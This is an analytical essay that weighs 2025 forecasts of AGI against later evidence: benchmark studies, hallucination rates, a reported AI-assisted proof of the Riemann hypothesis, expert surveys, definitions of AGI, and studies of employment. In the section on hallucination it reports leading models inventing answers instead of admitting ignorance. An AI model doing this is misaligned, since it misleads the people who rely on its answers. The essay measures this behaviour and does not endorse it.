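Marcus quoted another study, by Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, on whether GPT models really reason by analogy. Earlier researchers had reported that the models did well on problems such as "if abcd changes to abce, what does ijkl change to?" Lewis and Mitchell kept the form of the problem but scrambled the order of the alphabet, so that familiar sequences of letters no longer helped. People still did fairly well, but the GPT models did much worse. In another test, which used short stories, the order of the possible answers affected which one the models chose. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models were brittle "on most of the variations we tested."

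Webb, Holyoak and Lu, three of the earlier researchers, replied that the scrambled alphabets also test counting, because the solver has to work out how far apart two letters are in an unfamiliar order. They found that GPT-4 could solve the problems when it could run code to do the counting. Lewis and Mitchell had still shown that a good score on the standard problems did not carry over to close variants, even if counting was the cause. This matters for Roose's argument because he took success on a test as a sign of a more general ability.

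### GPT-4.5 and scaling

Marcus's remaining evidence was GPT-4.5, which he took as proof that the gains from scaling were running out. He thought the model was at most a small step toward AGI, and added that xAI's Grok 3 had also disappointed people despite being 15 times the size of Grok 2.

In its announcement of GPT-4.5, OpenAI reported that the model scored about 37% on AIME 2024, or 11 problems out of 30. GPT-4.5 was a much larger standard model than GPT-4o and solved about 8 more problems, while the reasoning model o1 solved 19 more than GPT-4o. This was good evidence that making standard models larger had become an expensive way to improve them, but not that AI progress was slowing, because OpenAI already had a better method and the time horizons METR measured grew about fortyfold over the next 20 months.

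### Which failures remained in late 2026

In *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* (November 2025), Marcus wrote that every model since GPT-4 had the same problems. He accepted that the models had improved, but only in degree, which was no longer true of mathematics a year later.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed the result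 with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," as Zvi quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

In his reply to Klein, Marcus wrote that AI was a "long, long, long way" from the originality of top human scientists. In mathematics, AI reached that level 20 months later. Contamination can't explain the result, since no proof existed for the model to memorize. But the proof checker Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so a model can make thousands of mistakes on the way to a correct proof. The result shows that an AI system, with some guidance from a mathematician, can produce original and very long arguments when a program catches its errors, but not that the same system would reason reliably about a legal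 case or a business plan.

Models still hallucinate, but the rate now varies widely between them. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and counts how often they guess instead of admitting they don't know. It reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum reasoning effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), it gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

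These rates cover only the questions a model did not answer correctly. If a model knew the answers to 70 out of 100 questions, a rate of 59% would mean about 18 false answers and 12 admissions of ignorance, while a rate of 4% would mean about one false answer. Marcus says that hallucination is inherent in language models. The highest rates support him, since one of the most capable models still invents answers more often than it admits ignorance. The lowest rate is hard to reconcile with his view, unless admitting ignorance on a quiz is much easier than staying accurate through a long piece of work.

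Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the best general description of the models' remaining weaknesses. She calls AI's abilities "profoundly uneven," with excellent work on some problems and surprising failures on similar ones. She argues that part of the problem is that benchmarks usually measure only how many answers are right. They don't show whether a model would still be right if the question were reworded, or whether it was right for the wrong reason. One system learned to recognize malignant skin lesions partly by detecting rulers, which doctors often include in photographs of malignant lesions.

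Open-ended work was still the models' clearest weakness. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (April 2026) cited findings that AI failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects and still struggled with long-term planning. METR's judgment tests and Epoch's trials on its own staff's work showed similar weaknesses in the autumn. The older results on word problems and analogies are a poorer guide to current systems because they come from models several generations old.

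### From test results to a date

Test results can't show when AGI will arrive, because the definition covers almost all cognitive tasks and each test samples only a few. A high score shows that a system can do one kind of work, but not how soon it will be able to do the others. If a system fails a test, it is not yet AGI, or at least falls short in one respect, but the failure doesn't show how long the problem will last. For example, GPT-4o scored 9% on AIME, a failure that lasted a few months.

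Trend lines are more useful, but they differ between kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model uses a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. If both were doubling every four months, the weaker skill would trail by about two years, which would matter little to someone planning for the next decade. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields. However, Marcus relayed unpublished results from the researcher Niloofar Mireshghallah in which progress looked exponential on a mathematics test but slower and closer to linear on a task about privacy and other people's beliefs.

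Even for software alone, the forecast date depends heavily on how the pace of doubling changes. The doublings should eventually come faster, because a system that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, but there is little data on when or by how much. In the forecasting model built by Kokotajlo's group, changing the one parameter that controls this speedup moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

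## Surveys of researchers and the meaning of "AGI"

Miles Brundage told Roose that short timelines had become "a near-consensus," but Roose didn't say in his column who shared it. Surveys from around that time don't show a near-consensus among AI researchers. These surveys are hard to use as evidence about AGI, though, because a small change in a question's wording can shift the answer by decades.

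### What the AAAI survey asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, published a report on the future of AI research in March 2025, the same month as the columns. AAAI's president recruited 24 experienced researchers to write the report, and the society also surveyed its wider community. The survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students (AAAI, 2025). Two-thirds were mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America.

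On one question, 76% of those who answered thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% chose reasoning, while 31% chose robots and other AI systems with bodies. The 76% may therefore describe far fewer than 475 people. Even with 150 answers, chance alone would rarely shift the result by more than 7 points, so it is unlikely to explain the majority. But those who answered may not be typical, since researchers with strong opinions about AGI had more reason to choose that topic.

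Answers to the question don't show when researchers expect AGI. A researcher who expects it by 2030 could still answer "very unlikely" if she thinks it will take a new approach that someone will soon find. Another could answer "likely" and expect the scaling to take 40 years. It is also unclear whether reasoning models, then only months old, counted as a current approach. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrowed the result to language models, although the question covered all current approaches.

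Answers to the questions on reasoning suggest that the doubters thought symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules of logic, was missing. Nearly 62% of those who answered estimated that it would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. Marcus has argued for a similar mixture for years. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits either view, because a language model wrote the argument and a logic-based program checked it.

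Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the Times, cited the AAAI survey in a May 16, 2025, article on why AGI was unlikely "anytime soon." The survey is good evidence against a near-consensus. Roose had conceded only that "some experts doubt that AGI is imminent," without saying how common the doubt was. But Metz's headline also depends on the assumption that whatever is missing will be slow to find, and OpenAI had released o1 only several months after GPT-4o.

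### All tasks or all occupations

The largest survey that does ask for dates is from the fall of 2023, when the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI venues the year before. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers," and told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Each of the 1,714 people who answered gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average curve reached a probability of 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

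A smaller group of 774 estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, again meaning that machines could do the work better and more cheaply. On average, they gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2116.

The two dates, 69 years apart, can't both be right if taken literally, because jobs are made of tasks and a machine that can do every task can do every job. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and don't know what causes it, but they offer some guesses. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about jobs, people had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, which may have made full automation seem more remote. They may also have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or given dates for adoption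 despite the instructions. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

The format of the question also affected the answers. Half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI doing all tasks, and their 50% date was 17 years away, in 2040. The other half gave probabilities for fixed periods, such as 20 years, and their 50% date was 34 years away, in 2057. Grace and colleagues gave both formats equal weight because they didn't know which was more accurate.

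The 10% chance by 2027 is more useful for judging the columns than the date of 2047. The year 2027 is around the start of Klein's window, and the forecast applies to a much higher bar than AGI as he and Roose used the word, since it covers plumbing and surgery as well as office work. Based on these answers, a typical researcher in 2023 would have considered Klein's forecast unlikely but not absurd. The average forecast was also moving closer to his. The 50% date for all tasks moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

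At least one of the survey's forecasts was far too slow. Respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, three years after the survey. When asked for an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, where AI has since improved fastest. Grace and colleagues had warned that their respondents were experts in AI research, which is a different skill from forecasting.

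The survey's respondents answered in October 2023, before the first reasoning models came out, but the journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, did not appear until October 2025. A RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), treats it as the most recent large expert survey as of early 2026. Language models drafted most of the RAND text, and human researchers checked and revised it.

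### Forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the panel's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the newest results on AGI, from a survey round held in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of each job's useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as the human labor.

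The median expert gave an 80% chance that, at some point before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the probabilities gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. The panel might not agree until some time after the system exists, but even allowing for that, the experts were far from a consensus that AGI would arrive this decade, more than a year after Brundage had described one.

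But the panel's short-range forecasts have been too cautious. In an earlier round, the median expert predicted that the best score on a test of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems after the survey closed, though the problems change and later sets may be harder.

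In the 2026 round, the median expert expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. By November, METR had measured time horizons of about a working week at 50% success. If horizons at 80% success are still four to six times shorter, they are now 7 to 10 hours, four years ahead of the experts' date. Being too slow on software is a reason to suspect that the panel's 2050 date for AGI is late, but it isn't proof, because the panel's definition of AGI extends to every office job.

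People who follow AI forecasting closely gave much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a survey about progress in 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. Brundage's remark fits this kind of group best, but about half of the participants still expected such AI to arrive after 2030. As a group, they predicted benchmark scores fairly accurately but underestimated AI companies' revenue.

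Forecasters' accuracy about 2025 doesn't settle whose AGI dates to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year about as well as those who expected it later. Forecasters can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about how much the improvements will change the world.

In November 2026 several forecasters moved their dates much closer. Defense One ran Croxton's (2026) article *'I was seriously wrong'* under a headline about superintelligence arriving as soon as the next year. The largest change came from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic to calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their forecasting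 model, published less than three months earlier, had given that a less than 4% chance of happening by November.

All of them now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. Simple extrapolations of several measures, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI already performs, gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher. The main weakness is the heavy reliance on METR's uncertain estimate for one company, which Lifland and colleagues call their biggest single source.

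Three days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he had put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was the speed of AI's advance in mathematics. In a debate on Patel's podcast on November 27, Ege Erdil, a researcher who has argued publicly for timelines of several decades, still expected a longer wait than Patel did, but his median had come down to 2040.

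| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% chance before 2100; if so, 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
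| Erdil, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About a 20% chance before 2029 |

The institute's experts answered before the autumn's results in mathematics, so their next dates may be earlier. The rows also describe different events, but that can't explain the whole spread. Sarma and colleagues conclude that people with similar training, working in the same organizations with the same data, often disagree widely even when they share a definition.

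Concern about AI is more widespread among researchers than agreement about when AGI will arrive. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could favor this without expecting AGI soon, for example because current systems already seem dangerous enough.

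### Four definitions of AGI

Researchers' answers can differ by 69 years depending on whether a survey asks about "tasks" or "occupations", so a forecast of "AGI" means little until the forecaster defines the term. Buchanan and Roose both meant a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can, but neither specified how well or how reliably it must do them, at what cost, or compared with which human. "Almost" also leaves open which tasks the system may fail.

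OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This definition is easier to meet than Buchanan's in one respect and harder in others. "Most" could mean 51%, so a system might qualify while failing at large areas of human thought. But the system must outperform people rather than match them and work largely without supervision, and economically valuable work includes a great deal of physical labor. A model that could do any office work but no factory work might meet Buchanan's definition but not the charter's.

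OpenAI also had a contractual definition of AGI with Microsoft, its largest backer. Read quotes a report by The Information, a technology news site, on documents that OpenAI gave to investors. Under the agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had the "capability" to generate the maximum profits that its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. OpenAI's board had "reasonable discretion" over declaring that AGI had been achieved.

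This definition includes a number, but it measures commercial success. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024 alone, mostly from advertising, and nobody considered its search engine AGI. A system that could do every cognitive task might also earn very little if several companies had one and competed on price. Because the test was whether a system was capable of making the profits, the board would have been judging a projection. It would also have had an interest in the outcome, since declaring AGI would have allowed OpenAI to end the partnership. In October 2025 the two companies announced that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration.

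The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is far more exact than any of these because it specifies a 90th percentile and a limit on cost. But a footnote to the same post sets a higher standard than the text does, describing AGI as a system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work.

### Read's case for dropping the word

In the week of Klein's episode, Read had asked journalists to stop using the term "AGI". He complained that people casually treated it as a technical benchmark when it had no universal test or widely accepted definition. In practice it could mean superintelligence, the automation of office jobs, or the moment when AI companies stop losing money. He didn't think a better definition could fix this, because he regarded general intelligence as a social and cultural idea whose meaning changes over time.

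He objected even more that the word makes people imagine a long process of development and adoption as a single event, which he compared to an "eschatological product announcement," and that the public can then only prepare for it in a panic. In his interview with CJR, he compared the idea to Dr. Frankenstein throwing the switch. He was willing to believe that AI might be the next printing press or internet, and said that journalists could call it powerful without mentioning AGI.

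Read was right that the term "AGI" hid disagreements, because the columnists who used it may not have had the same event in mind. But he went too far in suggesting that a measurable definition was impossible. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote one a year later, and its panel could answer questions about it. People may reject that definition, but it is clear enough that a forecast based on it can turn out to be wrong. A journalist who follows Read's advice still needs a phrase for AI that can do most office work, and must still decide how much work that means and how well the AI must do it.

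Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument in *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay published in AI Snake Oil in the spring of 2025. They argued that no capability threshold would have sudden effects once crossed, largely because businesses take so long to adopt new technology. They didn't think AGI could serve as a milestone, which should be a sign that something has changed and that people should act.

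Narayanan and Kapoor also took the usual definitions of AGI at face value. Under some of them, they wrote, it "isn't crazy" to think that OpenAI's o3 was already AGI, but "this says more about AGI than o3." Language models are mediocre at chess, yet one with internet access would count as superhuman because it could download a chess program. A reader objected that nobody thinks a person is smarter for using a chess computer. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed and said this was their point. They think comparing an AI system with an unaided human is misleading, because people can use AI too.

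That works well for professions in which a person with a tool does better than the tool alone. It works less well for chess, where a human partner now adds little to a strong program. If other kinds of work go the same way, AI alone will do about as well as a human with AI, and employers will have a reason to choose whichever costs less.

Another reader proposed a threshold that would matter immediately: a system as good at building language models as the people who built it. This is the best objection to the essay, and Lifland and colleagues' superhuman AI researcher is a more demanding version of the same threshold. METR's findings at Anthropic partly support each side. AI seems to have sped up AI research considerably, as the reader would expect, but gradually and while people were still doing some of the most important work. If that continues, researchers may pass the threshold without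 knowing exactly when. The effects could still be very large within a year or two, which is soon enough to matter to a government.

Roose had answered these complaints in advance. He wrote that arguments over "real" AGI "mostly won't matter" because humans were losing their monopoly on human-level intelligence anyway. His answer is reasonable for most of his advice, which didn't depend on AGI.

Roose's forecast of AGI in 2026 or 2027 can't be checked without a definition of AGI, and "human-level intelligence" is no clearer a term. In the month that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, leading models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its employees. To judge whether humans had lost their monopoly on human-level intelligence, a reader would need to know which kind of intelligence Roose meant, and he hoped to avoid that argument.

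### Claims to have reached AGI

Roose's most checkable prediction, that a company would soon claim to have created AGI, has roughly come true if read literally. In December 2025 Integral AI, a small start-up in Tokyo, announced what it called the first "AGI-capable" model, judged by its own criteria. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." Fridman had suggested testing for AGI by whether an AI could start and run a technology company worth a billion dollars. Huang thought an AI might manage this for a while, but he saw no chance that 100,000 such systems could build Nvidia.

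Roose presumably meant a leading AI developer, and Nvidia mainly sells chips to such companies. OpenAI could have claimed AGI when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but Altman told reporters that the model, though "generally intelligent," lacked something important because it didn't keep learning after its release. That month he also told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term." The joint statement that Anthropic's Jack Clark reproduced makes the narrower claim that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research. Roose's prediction covers the period up to the end of 2027.

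Companies could have commercial reasons either to claim that they have built AGI or to avoid the claim. A reader of *AI Snake Oil* thought they would rather keep promising AGI, because investors pay for the promise and might stop once it had arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that a start-up could make the claim for attention and force larger companies to follow. A company could also use the claim to raise more money, by telling investors that it was ready to automate the whole economy and needed only more data centers, or that it was now best placed to build superintelligence. Whether a company made the claim would therefore be weak evidence about the technology.

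Investors are making the prediction too. Nathan Benaich of Air Street Capital publishes an annual *State of AI Report* with forecasts for the next 12 months, and the last of the nine he published in October 2026 is "AGI 2027." Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that it comes without a definition. Under the report's usual grading rule, a prediction with several conditions counts as correct only if all of them are met. By that rule, two of the previous year's ten predictions were right, five were partly right and three were wrong. "AGI 2027" can't be graded this way because it has no conditions to check.

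A company could support its claim to have built AGI by publishing a definition beforehand and letting outsiders choose the tasks and grade the work, much as Epoch AI did with its own staff's jobs. The result would still apply only to the kinds of work they tested. An announcement without such a test would fulfill Roose's prediction, but readers would learn little from it about how much human work the system could do.

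## Evidence from jobs, productivity and the spread of technology

In the version of his column carried by the Oman Observer, Roose predicted that powerful AI would create "trillions of dollars in economic value" over the next decade. He also feared that most people would not notice it until it was eliminating their job or harming them in some other way. The first prediction is modest enough that many skeptics about AGI would accept it. The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year, so a technology that raised output by half a percent would add $5 trillion over ten years. The prediction about jobs is bolder, and by 2026 economists had enough payroll and tax data to start testing it.

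### Why capability is not impact

An AI system may be able to do a task for years before it changes how most people work. Narayanan and Kapoor base their account of AI on this point in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published a month after the columns. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, while people and organizations stay in control of it.

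They divide the path from laboratory to economy into stages, each with its own limits on speed. First, researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies then turn the method into products, such as an editor that writes code, though a model that is usually right may still be too unreliable to sell. Next, people have to learn to use the product, which takes longer where mistakes are dangerous. Finally, organizations, laws and professional norms have to adapt, which often requires many people to change at once.

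Narayanan's slides in *AI as Normal Technology* match each stage of AI's development and spread to a kind of evidence. Benchmarks measure methods, trials with users measure products, surveys measure early adoption, and economic indicators measure adaptation. Roose's mathematics scores and METR's time horizons measure methods, so they can't be used to judge progress in products, early adoption or adaptation.

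Narayanan's best example is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of Roose's independent experts, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The profession is now projected to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and he doesn't think the growth is due to an identified ability that radiologists have and AI lacks. An expert can therefore be roughly right about what AI will do and still be badly wrong about employment.

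Narayanan also argues that slow adoption holds back invention, because models have already learned what they can from the internet and must now learn from use, as self-driving cars did over decades. The advances in mathematics since then are a counterexample, but an unusual one, because a program can check a proof without feedback from customers.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the spread of AI should be judged by how much people use it and for what, rather than by the number of users, which is the usual evidence that it is spreading at record speed. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users tried one on a given day. Narayanan's slides include an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. If AI saves a quarter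 of the time people spend working with it, that much use would raise labor productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. To raise productivity by 5% at the same rate of saving, people would have to use AI for 20% of work hours.

Unlike Marcus's case against Klein, this argument doesn't depend on progress slowing down. Interest in the essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought its new supporters had misunderstood it. They wrote that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of their view either. That makes their view consistent but hard to test. They said that 2027 would look "pretty much like the world in 2025," but declined to describe 2035 or 2045.

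### Growth as a test of AI

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed using economic growth as the test for AGI, which would avoid arguments about definitions. In February 2025, he told Patel, in *Satya Nadella*, that companies announcing their own AGI milestones was "nonsensical benchmark hacking." He said the real benchmark was "the world growing at 10%," and for rich countries he mentioned 5% after inflation. At 10% a year, the world economy would double in about seven years, compared with 23 years at 3%.

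Nadella had a commercial reason to prefer this test, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave OpenAI something to gain by declaring AGI. It is also a very demanding test, since neither electricity nor the internet brought world growth of 10%. Growth like that would be overwhelming evidence that something had changed, but its absence proves little. A government that waited for the growth figures before preparing would start after the change had happened. Marcus complained that Klein had ignored Nadella's admission that AI's effect on GDP was still minimal. That was a fair point about the economy in early 2025, but it is weak evidence of what AI systems would be able to do by 2028.

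Nadella expected businesses to adopt AI slowly because they would have to change their processes. As a comparison, he described how a multinational prepared forecasts before email and spreadsheets, when people circulated faxes and interoffice memos and entered the numbers by hand.

By August 2025 the Times was publishing this more gradual view too. In a newsletter that Grunberg's *Safety* quotes at length, David Wallace-Wells wrote that AI hype was "passing out of its prophetic phase into something more quotidian." He noted that Eric Schmidt, Google's former head and a longtime enthusiast, now wanted Silicon Valley to stop obsessing over AGI and work on practical uses. Wallace-Wells still found other things abnormal. According to some surveys, more than half of Americans had used AI tools, a level the internet reached only after the dot-com crash. Students and teachers increasingly depended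 on them, and autonomous drones were fighting in Ukraine. He thought the past year might be reassuring but shouldn't give anyone much confidence about what came next.

The newsletter is better evidence of the mood than of the economy. The mood had shifted at the Times in particular, where Wallace-Wells, Klein, and Schmidt (with a co-author) all discussed Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in depth within about a month.

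### Danish workers and chatbots

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), first released two months after the columns, studied chatbot users in Denmark by linking survey answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved users an average of 3% of their time, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out effects on earnings or hours larger than 1%.

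Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) gave the March 2026 revision of their paper a new title, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, and put more emphasis on changes inside workplaces. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the main survey in late 2024. All worked in 11 occupations in which chatbots should matter most, including software developers, journalists, teachers and customer support staff. The researchers compared how pay and hours changed for people who adopted chatbots and similar people who did not, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If both groups' pay rose by 5%, the estimated effect on pay would be zero.

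The estimates were very close to zero, and the revised study rules out average effects above 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. The results were the same for daily chatbot users and for people who reported large gains. Weak adoption can't explain these results. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff, 93% of workers had used one at work, and 19% of users said they saved more than an hour a day.

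Among users, 85% said they spent much of the saved time on other work. Some of that work was new, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. AI also created extra work for 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot, mostly in dealing with students who used AI. Adopters were somewhat more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but there were too few of them to affect the average.

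The study has two limits that matter for the columns. Its records end in December 2024, before Deep Research and before AI agents could do hours of programming on their own. It also compares adopters with non-adopters, so it would miss any change that affected both groups equally. If clients began to use chatbots instead of hiring accountants, accountants could lose work whether or not their employer had adopted AI.

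### Young workers in the United States

The best-known evidence of harm to jobs comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated a study they first released in August 2025. They used data through June 2026 from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the data throughout. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

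They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in their sample rose by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% even in the most exposed occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by 10% in the other three. Relative to the other three, the exposed groups ended 19% behind, compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

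The gap came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, since the rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in both kinds of occupation. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used Anthropic's Claude mainly to do tasks for them, with no such decline in youth employment where people used it mainly to help with their own work. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office hiring would not obviously follow that pattern.

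Other explanations remain possible, and education is the most serious. The table shows how many percentage points youth employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind that in the least exposed fifth, after Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for other differences between occupations. The intervals are approximate and calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Differences allowed for | Gap | 95% interval |
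|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap and leaves open the possibility that AI exposure makes no difference. Something else may have hurt graduates' prospects. Alternatively, AI may be best at the kind of knowledge a degree provides, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it was meant to isolate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that either could be true and call their findings descriptive rather than causal.

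The payroll sample also contains too many large firms, and the gap looks smaller in national surveys. Employment in the more and less exposed occupations had begun to diverge before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The researchers reply that the exposed occupations had returned close to their earlier relative position by November 2022, and that the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked. The gap also remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

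The strongest challenge comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in early-career jobs in exposed occupations. The decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not, so Danish firms were probably not replacing junior staff with chatbots by the end of 2024. The American gap has widened since then, with much better models available, so the Danish result doesn't establish what happened in 2025 and 2026. Employers might also hold off hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon, even if they barely use it yet.

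### Employment in late 2026

U.S. job figures were weak in November 2026 but showed no collapse. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) reported that unemployment was 4.0% and payrolls shrank by 6,000. Companies had attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That averages about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than one million people U.S. employers normally lay off each month. Goldman also estimated that data centers had pushed construction employment 319,000 jobs above its trend.

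The layoff count is a poor measure of AI's effect and may be too high or too low. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than falling sales. And if employers are responding mainly by not hiring, as the payroll data suggest, the count leaves out most of the people affected.

Call centers show a clearer decline. Worldwide employment in them was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026). In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Those workers still count as employed, so an unemployment rate would not show the loss. The timing of the decline fits the spread of chatbots but doesn't prove that they caused it. The Philippine industry still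 added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

National totals can also hide a large change in a small group. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. Even if AI caused the entire gap, the missing jobs would be only about 1% of the sample's jobs, which is easy to miss when total employment in the sample rose by 6%.

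### How long a lag to expect

Past technologies took decades to raise productivity. Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* summarizes the economist Paul David's study of electrification. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Factory electrification took about forty years to spread widely, and productivity growth then accelerated sharply in the 1920s. The IMF (2025) cites the historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830, six decades after James Watt patented his engine. Steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity much, and factories had to reorganize around the new machines.

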